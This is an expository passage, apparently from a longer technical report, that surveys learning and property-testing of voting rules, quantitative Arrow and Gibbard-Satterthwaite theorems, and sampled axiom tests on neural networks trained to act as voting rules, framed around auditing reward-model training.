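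### Why most rules resemble no simple rule

So far the unknown rule has belonged to the learner's family. Procaccia and colleagues asked what happens if it can be any voting rule. They considered families whose size is at most exponential in the numbers of voters and alternatives, such as the scoring rules and the small voting trees. They proved that if the election is large enough, then for almost every voting rule, no member of such a family matches it on more than slightly over half of all profiles.

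The proof is a counting argument. With M possible profiles and m alternatives, there are m^M voting rules, because a rule can assign any winner to each profile. For each simple rule, the proof defines a ball containing every rule that agrees with it on at least a share 1/2 + ε of the profiles. Each ball contains at most a fraction m^(−εM) of all rules. M grows so fast with the number of voters that even an exponential number of balls contains almost none of the rules.

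Even in a small election, few voting rules are close to any scoring rule. Five voters ranking three alternatives can produce 7,776 profiles, so there are 3^7,776 possible rules, a number with 3,711 digits. At most about 2.4 billion of them are scoring rules. A randomly chosen rule agrees with a given scoring rule on about a third of the profiles, and the chance that it agrees with any scoring rule on at least half of the profiles is below 1 in 10^189.

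Almost all the rules in this count are arbitrary tables of winners that nobody would use, but some rules that are easy to describe are also far from every scoring rule. Under flipped veto, each voter gives one point to the alternative they rank last, and the alternative with the most points wins. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with m alternatives, no scoring rule agrees with flipped veto on more than 1/m of the profiles, which is 5% for 20 alternatives. In reward learning, a bug that swapped the preferred and rejected responses would reverse the voters' wishes in a similar way.

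An auditor who does not know which family the rule belongs to therefore cannot assume that the best-fitting simple rule is a good approximation. Testing on the fresh profiles will reveal a bad fit, so the auditor is unlikely to be misled, but a bad fit gives no information about the axioms, because the real rule might satisfy all the axioms of the fitted family or none. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their theorem weights all profiles equally, and that scoring rules or small trees might still approximate some important families well.

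### Committee rules and axioms

Later work extended these results to elections that choose a committee of k of the m alternatives. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, studied rules in which each voter approves some alternatives and gives every committee a score. The score depends only on how many alternatives the voter approves and how many of those are on the committee. Such a rule has on the order of k(m − k) score parameters. Learning it requires a number of examples at least proportional to that count, and their upper bound on the number needed is higher by a factor of about k · ln m · ln(1/ε).

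One of the paper's illustrations is a website that picks the 20 best of more than 100 theatre performances each week. Experts choose the list for ten weeks, and the site then uses a rule fitted to their choices. For exactly 100 performances, the rule has 1,699 parameters, so ten examples are far too few to guarantee an accurate fit on every distribution.

An auditor can have enough examples to determine the rule and still be unable to compute it. A linear program would have to compare the winning committee with every alternative, and there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20 performances from 100. A shortcut is unlikely to exist, because Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that even for a single profile, it is hard in the worst case to decide whether some rule of this kind, other than the one that scores all committees zero, makes a given committee win.

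*A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) uses hyperplanes to describe both voting rules and axioms. It represents each profile as a list of counts, one for each possible ballot. A rule is linear if a finite set of hyperplanes divides the space of these lists into regions and the winners depend only on the region. An axiom is linear if the committees it permits depend only on regions defined in this way. If a rule and an axiom are both linear, hyperplanes separate the profiles where the rule satisfies the axiom from those where it doesn't. An auditor who has fitted a linear rule can therefore look for profiles where the fitted rule violates the axiom by solving inequalities instead of sampling, then run one of those profiles through the real rule to check that it also violates the axiom.

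In this framework, people can also teach an algorithm an axiom by marking the acceptable committees for some sample profiles. The number of examples needed depends heavily on the assumptions built into the algorithm. Xia considers a broad family of proportionality axioms, which protect groups of like-minded voters. Even with five alternatives, which allow 32 possible approval ballots, the family's dimension is above 100 million.

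A narrower family contains the approximate versions of a single axiom, core stability. Core stability rules out a committee if a group of voters would all prefer a smaller committee that the group is large enough to be entitled to choose. The approximate versions differ only in how large the group must be and how much its members must gain. For committees of two out of five alternatives, this family's dimension is at most 84.

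### From a learner to a tester

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron linked learning to property testing in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*. Ron (2008) summarizes the result in *Property Testing* as showing that testing whether a function belongs to a family is no harder than proper learning, in which the learner must return a member of that family. An auditor could test at a distance of 1% as follows.

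1. Run a proper learner with its target error set to 0.5%.
2. Compare the rule it returns with the real rule on 2,000 fresh profiles.
3. Reject if they disagree on 15 or more.

If the real rule belongs to the family and the learner succeeds, the auditor should expect at most 10 disagreements. If the real rule is at least 1% away from every rule in the family, including the one the learner returned, the auditor should expect at least 20. In either case, the third step goes wrong at most about 10% of the time.

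The auditor can test the axiom itself by using the family of all rules that satisfy it, but such families tend to be very large. With two candidates and 100 voters, there are about 10^29 profiles with exactly 50 votes for each candidate, and a monotone rule can pick either winner in each of them independently. The family of monotone rules therefore has a dimension of at least 10^29. Alternatively, the auditor can use a small family whose members all satisfy the axiom. Acceptance then limits how far the real rule can be from satisfying the axiom, but a rejected rule may still satisfy it without belonging to the family.

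Testing can take fewer examples than learning, but often only slightly fewer. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, compared the two for testers that receive only random examples from an unknown distribution. One family of functions they studied, halfspaces, corresponds to weighted majority voting between two candidates. Learning the weights of n voters takes on the order of n examples, and testing whether such weights exist takes at least on the order of n/log n. This is because any results on a suitable small set of profiles can be fit by some choice of weights, but the same isn't true of a much larger set. When the number of different profiles in the distribution is unknown, a tester needs many examples to distinguish the two cases.

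For monotone rules, Blais and colleagues found a larger reduction in the number of examples needed. That number is a power of the dimension with an exponent below 1, but when the dimension is 10^29, even its square root is about 300 trillion.

*Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* (2026) notes that a learner that must succeed on every distribution still needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even if it can choose the profiles. Choosing the profiles can help a tester greatly. If all profiles are equally likely, a constant number of queries is enough to test whether a rule is a weighted majority, however many voters there are. But weights can be negative, so an auditor interested in monotonicity would still have to check their signs. The contrarian rule, for example, is a weighted majority that gives the first voter a negative weight and every other voter a weight of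 zero.

### Large reward models

For a large reward model, the auditor has no small family of rules to fit. The dimension of neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With a dimension of one billion and an error of 1%, the auditor would need at least about 6 billion examples, which is probably more than the developer used for training.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, reached a similar conclusion for fairness audits. In their setting, a company tells the auditor which family its model comes from. After the audit, it may switch to any other model in the family that gives the same answers to the audited questions. The auditor wants to reliably estimate demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. They proved that if the family can fit any data,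 no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling, even one that adapts to earlier answers. In experiments with standard models for tabular data, the families best able to fit random labels also left the company the most room to change its model's fairness after a random audit.

The theorem is about parity measures, but the same reasoning applies to unanimity. If the untested pairs could have any scores, correct scores on the tested pairs give no information about any particular untested pair, and the auditor has only the 3/N limit. In real networks, however, training tends to give similar responses similar scores. An auditor may reasonably expect this to help, but these theorems do not provide a bound based on it.

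The training procedure follows the Borda rule under ideal conditions, so Borda is a simple candidate for its voting rule, whereas the trained model has no such candidate. An auditor could therefore compare the procedure with Borda directly instead of fitting a rule to examples. If training produced the Borda winner on each of 300 random datasets, its distance from every axiom that Borda satisfies would be below 1% on that distribution. A mismatch would show that the conditions were not ideal, but not which axioms had failed. Even if every dataset matched, training might still violate an axiom on up to 1% of datasets, and neural networks that imitate a voting rule accurately do not always satisfy its axioms.

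## What nearly satisfying several axioms at once implies

An audit might find that a training procedure almost always satisfies several axioms that no rule can satisfy together. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule respecting unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives fails to produce a ranking on at least one profile. Three alternatives and n voters give 6^n profiles, so the failure rate on uniformly random rankings could be as low as 6^(−n). For 100 voters that is about 1.5 in 10^78, too low for any audit to detect.

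Quantitative versions of the theorem show that, in large electorates, failures can be this rare only if the rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly ignores the voters' views of some alternative. However, the minimum failure rates they guarantee for other rules are also extremely small, and they assume preferences much more random than those of real annotators.

### How often cycles must occur

These theorems usually require independence to hold exactly but allow outcomes that are not rankings. An independent rule in effect holds a separate election for each pair of alternatives, and the results can form a cycle (an intransitive outcome).

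Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates how often pairwise majority produces a cycle. Let a be +1 if A beats B and −1 otherwise, and define b for B against C and c for C against A in the same way. Then (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 equals 1 if there is a cycle and 0 otherwise, so by symmetry the probability of a cycle is (1 + 3E[ab])/4, where E[ab] is the average of ab. When rankings are uniformly random, one voter's answers on two of these pairs have a correlation of −1/3. In a large electorate, the probability of a cycle is then about 8.8%, and 50 random profiles have a 99% chance of including at least one.

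In 2002 Gil Kalai asked whether something similar holds for all independent rules. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) states the question as whether, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0, the same for any number of voters, such that a rule with cycles on at most a share δ of profiles must be ε-close to a dictatorship or to breaching unanimity. Kalai proved this for three alternatives and rules that treat them alike, with δ proportional to ε. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) proved it for all independent rules and any number of alternatives, with δ = e^(−C₁/ε^21) for a constant C₁. Keller improved this to δ = C₂ε³ for three alternatives, where C₂ is another constant.

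In both theorems, independence must hold on every profile, and only transitivity is approximate. Each voter picks one of the six rankings with equal probability, independently of the others. The distance ε is the share of profiles on which the rule differs from the nearest rule that satisfies independence and never gives a cycle. With three alternatives, such a rule follows one voter's ranking, reverses one voter's ranking, or always puts the same alternative at the top or the bottom.

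A rule can always satisfy unanimity and still be close to violating it. Suppose a rule ranks each pair alphabetically unless every voter prefers the opposite order. It always satisfies unanimity, but with 100 random voters it almost always returns A, B, C. A rule can therefore pass a unanimity test while ignoring nearly all the ballots. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, gives a similar example for voters who sort objects into categories, and proves a counterpart of Mossel's theorem for that problem.

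Mossel's proof relies partly on swing voters. If one voter can often change the result of A against B and another can often change the result of B against C, there are enough profiles on which both can do so at once. On each of those profiles, at least one of the 36 combinations of the two voters' rankings produces a cycle.

Keller also showed that ε³ is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The example is a rule that always ranks B above A, and ranks B above C and C above A unless a large enough majority disagrees. For each of the latter two pairs, such a majority occurs on a share ε of profiles. A cycle requires both majorities at once, which the correlation of −1/3 makes unlikely. With ε at 1% and a large electorate, the rule produces a cycle on only about 3.5 profiles in a million. Cycles are this rare because the rule puts B first on at least 99% of profiles.

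The constants are too small for an audit to use. Keller's explicit threshold is the smaller of ε³/50,000 and a fixed constant of roughly e^(−2^10,500,000), which comes from using Mossel's theorem for the larger distances. For any electorate that could exist, the trivial bound of 6^(−n) is higher than that constant. Mossel also gives a bound that depends on n but has a more reasonable constant. With 100 voters, it implies that a rule more than 10% away from every cycle-free independent rule gives a cycle on at least about 4 in 10^17 profiles. Ruling out that rate would take about 80 quadrillion tests without a cycle.

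Stronger assumptions about the rule give a more useful figure. Mossel cites a result about rules that are balanced, meaning each alternative wins each pairing half the time, and that give no voter much influence. Pairwise majority produces the fewest cycles of any such rule, so in a large electorate all of these rules give a cycle at least about 8.8% of the time.

### When independence is also approximate

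*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2010) allows consistency and independence to fail occasionally, and covers yes-or-no judgments as well as rankings. The inconsistency index is the probability that consistent individual opinions lead to an inconsistent collective one, such as a cycle. For each question, the dependency index is the probability that the collective answer changes when the voters keep their answers to that question and draw new opinions on everything else. Each index is the failure rate of a simple random test. Nehama therefore treats this as a property-testing problem and asks what can be learned from these separate tests about whether a rule is both consistent and independent.

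In one of Nehama's examples, a committee will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable. A third of the members think it is both, a third think it is only secure, and a third only scalable. Two-thirds of the members therefore accept each criterion, but only a third want to deploy. The only rules that are always consistent and independent here are those that always reject one of the criteria and oligarchies, which accept a proposition only when every member of some fixed group accepts it. Nehama proved that a rule with low enough values on both indices is close to one of these rules, but the permitted values shrink in proportion to 1/n².

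Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, removed the dependence on n for rules that are exactly independent. Their theorem concerns a test of a single voting function f. The tester tosses a coin for each voter's opinion on each criterion, which gives two lists of votes, x and y. A third list, x ∧ y, records a yes for each voter who said yes to both. The rule passes if

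f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y)

so that the collective conclusion is yes exactly when both criteria pass. If f is the majority rule and there are three voters, both criteria pass 25% of the time, but a majority supports the conclusion only 15.6% of the time. The rule fails the test in the remaining 9.4% of cases. With many voters, only about a quarter of them accept both criteria, and the failure rate approaches 25%. The same inconsistency could arise for a developer who takes separate majority votes on whether a response is accurate, safe and acceptable, if acceptable means both accurate and safe.

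Oligarchies and constant rules never fail the test, and Filmus and colleagues proved that any rule that fails rarely enough is close to one of them. The test can also detect dictatorship, because an oligarchy of k voters returns yes on a random list with probability 2^(−k). A rule that nearly always passes and returns yes half the time must therefore be close to a dictatorship.

Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, extended these results to any logical relation between yes-or-no questions. Voters must still be independent, but their opinions may follow any distribution that gives every consistent opinion positive probability. The permitted failure rate δ can be far smaller than Keller's, because in their proof 1/δ grows like a tower of exponentials as ε shrinks.

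They also describe a rule that passes nearly every test but is not close to any rule of the same form that always passes. Suppose the conclusion is yes unless both criteria are met. A rule that uses the same voting function for all three questions is always consistent only if it is a dictatorship. Their function depends mainly on the first two voters. When at most 60% of all voters say yes, it returns yes only if both of these two do, and when more than 60% say yes, it needs only one of them. On random votes, about 50% say yes to each criterion and about 75% to the conclusion, so the function almost always requires both voters on the criteria and one on the conclusion, which makes the answers consistent. An auditor who inferred a dictatorship from these test results would be wrong, although two voters do decide nearly every outcome.

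### What this implies for reward scores

Reward scores cannot form a cycle, so the training procedure must let other responses affect the order of a pair, override unanimous preferences, or follow one annotator. Nehama's independence test measures how often the order of A and B depends on a third response, C.

1. Draw a random profile and find which of A and B the procedure ranks higher.
2. Keep each voter's order of A and B, but draw a new position for C in each ranking.
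3. Run the procedure again and record a violation if the order of A and B has changed.

Idealised Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda rule, so its failure rate can be calculated. Each voter gives whichever of A and B they prefer a lead of 2 points if they rank C between the two, and 1 point otherwise. The difference between A's and B's total scores before the redraw has a correlation of 8/9 with the difference afterwards. In a large electorate, the order of A and B therefore changes with probability arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15%. Twenty tests would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one violation, but in reward learning they would take 40 training runs.

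Nehama's argument also gives a minimum for the largest dependency index of other rules that always produce a ranking. It uses a new rule that orders each pair the way the original rule most often does when the votes on that pair stay fixed. The new rule is independent. With three alternatives, if every dependency index is at most δ, the two rules differ on at most 6δ of profiles. The original never gives a cycle, so the new rule gives one on at most 6δ of profiles. When the original is Borda, the new rule is pairwise majority, which gives a cycle 8.8% of the time. At least one pair must then have a dependency index of about 1.5% or more. This minimum is a tenth of the true value.

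Suppose an audit with many voters finds that every index is below 1%. The new rule then gives a cycle on at most 6% of profiles, which is too few for a balanced rule without influential voters. Either some annotator has a lot of influence, or the procedure favours some responses regardless of the votes. The second is quite plausible, since reward-model training may well violate neutrality. So a procedure could do well on the independence test because the votes being changed have little effect on its output. But if an auditor assumes only that the rule is well over 10% away from every cycle-free independent rule, the theorems guarantee very little. With 100 voters, Mossel's bound shows only that the dependency index is at least about 6 in 10^18.

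### Incentives to misreport

By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule for choosing a winner can elect at least three alternatives and is not a dictatorship, then on some profile a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) concerns how often this works when one voter replaces their ranking with a random one. Suppose the rule is at least ε away from a dictatorship and from electing only two of the three alternatives. Then, on uniformly random profiles, the voters' success probabilities add up to at least Cε⁶, or C′ε² if the rule treats the alternatives alike, where C and C′ are positive constants.

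They first prove that if misreporting rarely benefits a voter, moving alternative C in the voters' rankings rarely switches the winner between A and B. They use this to construct an independent rule with few cycles, then apply Keller's theorem, or Kalai's for rules that treat the alternatives alike. They describe the constant C as extremely low but the constant C′ as reasonable.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extended the result to any number of alternatives. The share of profiles on which some voter can gain by misreporting is at least an inverse polynomial in the number of voters, the number of alternatives and 1/ε. This bound can still be very small. An earlier theorem of the same kind, for rules that treat the alternatives alike, guarantees a success probability of only about 3 in 10^40 with 100 voters, four alternatives and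 ε at 10%. An audit in which one annotator at a time misreports could easily miss manipulation that rare.

### Annotators who tend to agree

Nehama calls the assumption of uniformly random opinions "certainly unrealistic" but defends it as a way to prove minimum failure rates. If another distribution gives every profile at least s times its probability under uniform opinions, the failure rate is at least s times the uniform rate. But s can be tiny. If each of 100 annotators independently ranks the responses in the order A, B, C with probability 20% and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random, s is 0.8^100, about 2 in 10 billion.

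No theorem can give a positive minimum for every distribution, because a distribution might include only profiles on which the rule works well. Friedgut and colleagues make this point about misreporting. Mossel extended the quantitative Arrow theorem to independent voters with unequal probabilities, as long as each ranking is as likely as its reverse. The exponent in the bound then changes from 21 to 3 + 1/(2α²), where α is the probability of the least likely ranking. If α is 1%, the exponent is 5,003. Later work also covers distributions without this symmetry.

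Even where the theorem applies, its conclusion may not indicate a fault. With 1,000 of the annotators who lean towards A, B, C, pairwise majority produces a cycle in fewer than one in a billion profiles. It almost always returns A, B, C, so it is close to a rule that always puts A first, as the theorem concludes. But it puts A first because most annotators prefer A, and it would put C first if they leaned towards C, B, A.

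Real annotators' opinions may also be correlated because they influence one another or share a background. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, model this with a parameter β that measures how strongly every voter tends to agree with all the others. Each individual voter is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. In large electorates, the probability of a cycle under pairwise majority falls from 8.8% at β = 0 to 3.9% at 0.5 and 0.9% at 0.7. Below β = 0.75, a quantitative Arrow theorem still holds, with a minimum failure rate that does not depend on the number of voters. Above 0.75, the probability of a cycle under pairwise majority is exponentially small in the number of voters, even though no voter dictates the result and no alternative has a fixed place. But in a second model, where each voter is correlated with only one other, the theorem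 holds at every fixed strength of agreement.

A reward-model training procedure could benefit from strong agreement of the first kind. If the developer trains on majority choices, idealised training is equivalent to the Copeland rule and returns the majority ranking whenever one exists. With β above 0.75 and many annotators, such training would almost never violate independence, and it would still respect unanimity and have no dictator. Arrow's theorem therefore does not imply any minimum rate of violations on real preference data, so an auditor has to measure the rate on profiles that resemble those data.

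## Sampled axiom tests on neural networks trained to vote

Several groups have trained small neural networks to act as voting rules and measured how often the networks violate axioms. Such a network takes a whole profile of ballots as input and returns the winners, so a tester can change the ballots and get a new result without retraining. The study closest to an axiom audit, *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025), describes a network that picks the right winners on about 95% of profiles but violates neutrality on nearly 20%.

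### How the tests work

Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared three network designs. A multilayer perceptron connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, takes the profile as a grid with one column per voter. A word-embedding classifier treats each ballot as a word and turns it into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists and passes the average to a small perceptron. The average does not depend on the order of the ballots, so this network always satisfies anonymity.

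Each network had 0.5 to 1.8 million weights and was trained on about 3 million profiles, labelled with the winners under Plurality, Borda or Copeland. The profiles had up to 77 voters and 7 alternatives and came from one of four distributions. In the first, all rankings are equally likely. In the Mallows model, ballots scatter around a reference ranking. In the urn model, voters tend to repeat earlier ballots. In the Euclidean model, voters and alternatives are points on a plane, and voters prefer closer alternatives.

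For each axiom, a profile scores 1 if the network satisfies the axiom on it, −1 if the network violates it, and 0 if the axiom does not apply. The satisfaction degree is the share of applicable profiles that score 1. Hornischer and Terzopoulou estimated it from 400 applicable profiles per axiom, drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

Testing the Condorcet principle or unanimity takes one network output per profile. Unanimity here means that an alternative must not win if every voter prefers a particular other one. For anonymity, the tester shuffles the voters 50 times, and the profile scores 1 only if the winners never change. For neutrality, the tester renames the alternatives 50 times and checks that the new winners match the renaming.

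Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives takes far more work. For each winner-loser pair, the tester samples four new rankings per voter that keep the voter's order of those two, and combines them into 256 new profiles. The loser must still lose in all of them. With one winner and six losers, this produces 1,536 altered profiles for each original.

A satisfaction degree based on sampled changes is usually too high, because the tester can miss violations. If 1% of the ways to shuffle a profile's voters change the winner, 50 random shuffles find none of them 61% of the time. The satisfaction degree also depends on how many changes the tester tries. In the previous section's test, a single redraw changes Borda's order of two alternatives about 15% of the time. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's test, where one bad result among hundreds is enough to fail a profile, Borda violates independence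 on 63% of profiles.

### High accuracy with many neutrality violations

The word-embedding classifier trained on Plurality got the winners wrong on 4.6% of profiles but violated neutrality, which Plurality always satisfies, on 19.5% (78 of 400). The other designs and target rules showed the same pattern under all four distributions. Perceptrons and convolutional networks also violated anonymity often, though usually less often than neutrality. No network violated unanimity, and those trained on Copeland rarely failed to elect a Condorcet winner.

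The test profiles came from the training distribution, although *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* associates these violations with tests on unfamiliar distributions. The way the tests count errors can explain much of the gap.

Let ε be the share of uniformly random profiles on which a network gets the winners wrong. Renaming the alternatives in a uniformly random profile produces another uniformly random profile, so the network is also wrong on each renamed version with probability ε. Since the target rule is neutral, a neutrality test can fail only if the network is wrong on the original profile or on at least one of its 50 renamed versions. The probability of that is at most

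ε + 50ε = 51ε

One of the paper's examples has an error ε of 2.8%. The upper bound on the failure rate, 51ε, is then 143%, so accuracy gives no guarantee. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% requires an error of about 0.1%. The same calculation applies to 50 shuffles of the voters.

A small error can cause a high failure rate on the neutrality test when each profile is tested with many renamings of the alternatives. Suppose a network copies Plurality perfectly on elections with five alternatives, except that it picks a wrong winner whenever the first voter ranks them A, B, C, D, E. This error affects one profile in 120, or 0.8%. With 50 random renamings per profile, at least one will often give the first voter that ranking, so the network fails the test on about 35% of profiles. With one renaming per profile, it would fail on less than 2%.

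The network differs from a neutral rule on only 0.8% of profiles, so its distance from neutrality is still at most 0.8%. The 35% is the share of profiles for which the network differs from that rule on at least one of the 50 candidate relabelings that the tester tried.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou interpret their result in two ways. Pessimistically, the violations are surprisingly common, because a network with such high accuracy should have learned the idea of the rule, including its neutrality. Optimistically, the violations are surprisingly rare, because the network must be right on 50 permutations to pass the neutrality test but on only one profile to count as accurate.

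If a network with a 4.6% error rate made mistakes independently on the original profile and its 50 renamed versions, it would make at least one mistake 91% of the time. The measured failure rate was 19.5%, so the mistakes must cluster on certain profiles, probably close elections, which remain close after renaming. The gap between accuracy and neutrality is therefore weak evidence that the network has failed to learn the rule's principles, although each of the 78 failures is still a violation of neutrality.

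Accuracy is more informative about axioms that concern one profile at a time. Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so a network trained on Copeland can violate the Condorcet principle only on a profile where it gets the winner wrong. If 75% of profiles have a Condorcet winner and the network is wrong on 5% of all profiles, it violates the principle on at most 6.7% of the profiles that have one. This explains why the measured Condorcet losses were small.

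The 51ε limit depends on the distribution. If the Mallows reference ranking is always A, B, C, a network could score well by favouring A regardless of the ballots. Renaming the candidates would then produce profiles unlike any in the accuracy test, so even perfect accuracy would not limit neutrality violations.

Accuracy also varies between training runs. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the word-embedding classifier ten times on Plurality, leaving out a different tenth of one dataset each time, and accuracy ranged from 95.8% to 99.9%. The best run's accuracy limits neutrality failures to about 5%, but the worst run's is too low to give any limit. Test results for one network may therefore not hold for another of the same design.

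### Teaching the axiom or building it in

Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether training on examples of an axiom helps a network satisfy it. They took labelled profiles, renamed the alternatives or shuffled the voters, and added the results to the training data with the correct winners. They compared this with adding the same number of freshly sampled profiles. The extra examples did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity more than fresh profiles did, and neutrality was almost always worse for the convolutional network and the word-embedding classifier. The renamed copies did reduce the need for fresh profiles, since the accuracy of the perceptron and the word-embedding classifier hardly fell when only 10% of the profiles were fresh and the rest were copies.

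A more dependable remedy is to make violations impossible. To make a network neutral, the developer can run it on every version of a profile with the alternatives renamed, change the names back in each output, and average the outputs. This is feasible for five alternatives, which have 120 possible renamings. Averaging over every order of 55 voters is infeasible because there are about 10^73 orders.

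*Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) used network designs that treat the ballots as an unordered set. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) describes a network that is neutral by design and matches Borda perfectly but Plurality only 92% of the time. An exactly neutral network can therefore still pick the wrong winner.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou also trained networks without any target rule, using loss functions that penalise axiom violations. The table gives satisfaction degrees, in percent, for some of these networks and for four existing rules. The profiles were uniformly random, with up to 55 voters and 5 alternatives. Stable Voting is a recent rule based on head-to-head margins.

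| Rule or network | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Unanimity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Perceptron, averaged over all renamings | 89.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 42.2 |
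| Perceptron, averaged over 120 sampled renamings and shuffles | 89.8 | 86.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 36.5 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Word-embedding classifier | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 |
| Word-embedding classifier, averaged over all renamings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

Averaging over all renamings of the candidates raised the word-embedding classifier's neutrality from 72.5% to 100%. Averaging over only a sample of renamings and shuffles left the perceptron's neutrality at 86.8%, because only the full average guarantees neutrality. High axiom satisfaction also doesn't show which voting rule a network has learned. The averaged classifier scores about as well as the best existing rules, but its winners differed from those of each existing rule on at least 9% of profiles.

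### What 400 profiles can resolve

With 400 profiles, the 72.5% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to separate the plain classifier from the averaged one on neutrality, but not to rank the best rules. Stable Voting leads the averaged classifier by 1.8 points on independence, but the margin of error on that difference is almost 7 points. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five rounds of testing, the averaged classifier led instead, by 45.9% to 40.5%. It also moved ahead on the average over all five axioms, by 0.4 points, which is still within the margin of error.

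Small differences between a network and its target rule call for the same caution. In one comparison, the rule satisfied the Condorcet principle on 73.25% of profiles, and the network trained on that rule did so on 79.75%. If the two figures come from separate samples, the margin of error on the 6.5-point difference is about 6 points.

A network can satisfy an axiom more often than the rule it was trained on, because its mistakes can bring it closer to another rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite an experiment in which Burka and colleagues trained a perceptron on Plurality with three alternatives and seven voters. The perceptron agreed with Plurality on 86% of profiles and with Borda on 95%, and Borda elects Condorcet winners more often than Plurality does.

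The scores of 100 in the table are not all equally well supported. The averaged classifier satisfies neutrality and anonymity by design, so those scores need no test. Its score on unanimity comes from 400 profiles with no violations, which is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.75%. When ballots are uniformly random, voters rarely all agree on how to rank any pair of candidates unless there are very few voters, so more than 99% of the profiles to which unanimity applies have ten voters or fewer. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about elections with 50 voters.

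The independence scores need a similar correction. An election with two alternatives has no irrelevant ones, so the axiom holds automatically. Because the number of alternatives was random, about a quarter of the applicable profiles had only two. Copeland's 28% therefore implies that it passed on only a few percent of the larger elections. An auditor should report results separately for each size of election, since elections too small to violate the axiom can account for most of an overall score.

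### Committees and abstaining voters

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026) ran much larger tests on networks that elect committees. Each profile had 50 voters and five to seven alternatives. For every training profile, a program searched all possible committees for the one that violated the fewest of 13 axioms, and the networks learned to predict that committee. The tests used 25,000 profiles for each combination of distribution, number of alternatives and committee size.

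With seven alternatives, the networks violated an axiom in 1.7% of checks, averaged over all 13 axioms. The Borda rule, which here elects the alternatives with the highest scores, did so in 2.1%, random committees in 23.7%, and the best possible committees in 0.9%. Borda's similar violation rate suggests that a rule people can understand can achieve much of the networks' good performance.

These rates are not comparable with satisfaction degrees, because Caiata and colleagues divide by all profiles, including those to which an axiom does not apply. One of their axioms says that if all voters have the same k favourites, those must form the committee of k. Even random committees violate it on only 7.1% of profiles, because voters seldom agree so completely. A low violation rate can therefore mean either that the rule is good or that the axiom rarely applies, so a report should also give the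 number of applicable cases.

The average can also hide changes in individual axioms. The networks violated the committee version of the Condorcet principle on 1.5% of profiles, compared with 3.6% for the committees they were trained to predict, but they did worse than those committees on several axioms about fair representation. Training on only six axioms, which together imply the other seven, gave worse results even on those six, with a violation rate of 6.9% instead of 2.8%. Caiata and colleagues think the logically redundant axioms provide a useful extra training signal.

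On real preference data from PrefLib, networks trained on a mixture of the artificial distributions had a violation rate of 10.2%, about six times their rate in the artificial elections. The rate for random committees was 30.3%, only moderately higher than in the artificial elections, so the networks' increase probably comes in part from the change of distribution.

In an extended version from 2025, Caiata and colleagues explain why they renamed the alternatives at random in every profile. In one of their distributions, all voters in a profile have the same ranking, and without renaming, that ranking would be the same in every profile. A network could then learn to always elect the first few names without using the ballots, and a test on profiles from the same distribution would not reveal this.

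All 13 axioms concern one profile at a time. Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVoting*, tested a two-profile axiom, participation (no voter should gain by staying home). Their networks return a lottery, meaning a probability of winning for each candidate. For every k, voting must make a voter at least as likely to get one of their k favourite candidates as abstaining would. The participation loss measures the largest shortfall for any voter. (The printed formula compares the two lotteries in the opposite order, presumably by mistake.)

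With 11 candidates and 44 voters, checking participation on one profile takes 45 network outputs. Copeland violates participation, so a perfect copy of it should too. A network trained on Copeland reproduced its lotteries with an average error that rounds to zero, and had a participation loss of 0.222. Plurality satisfies participation, but the network trained on it had a loss of 0.071, with an average error of only 0.0005. That error was measured on profiles with 44 voters, while the participation test also uses the network's outputs on the 43-voter profiles left after removing one voter.

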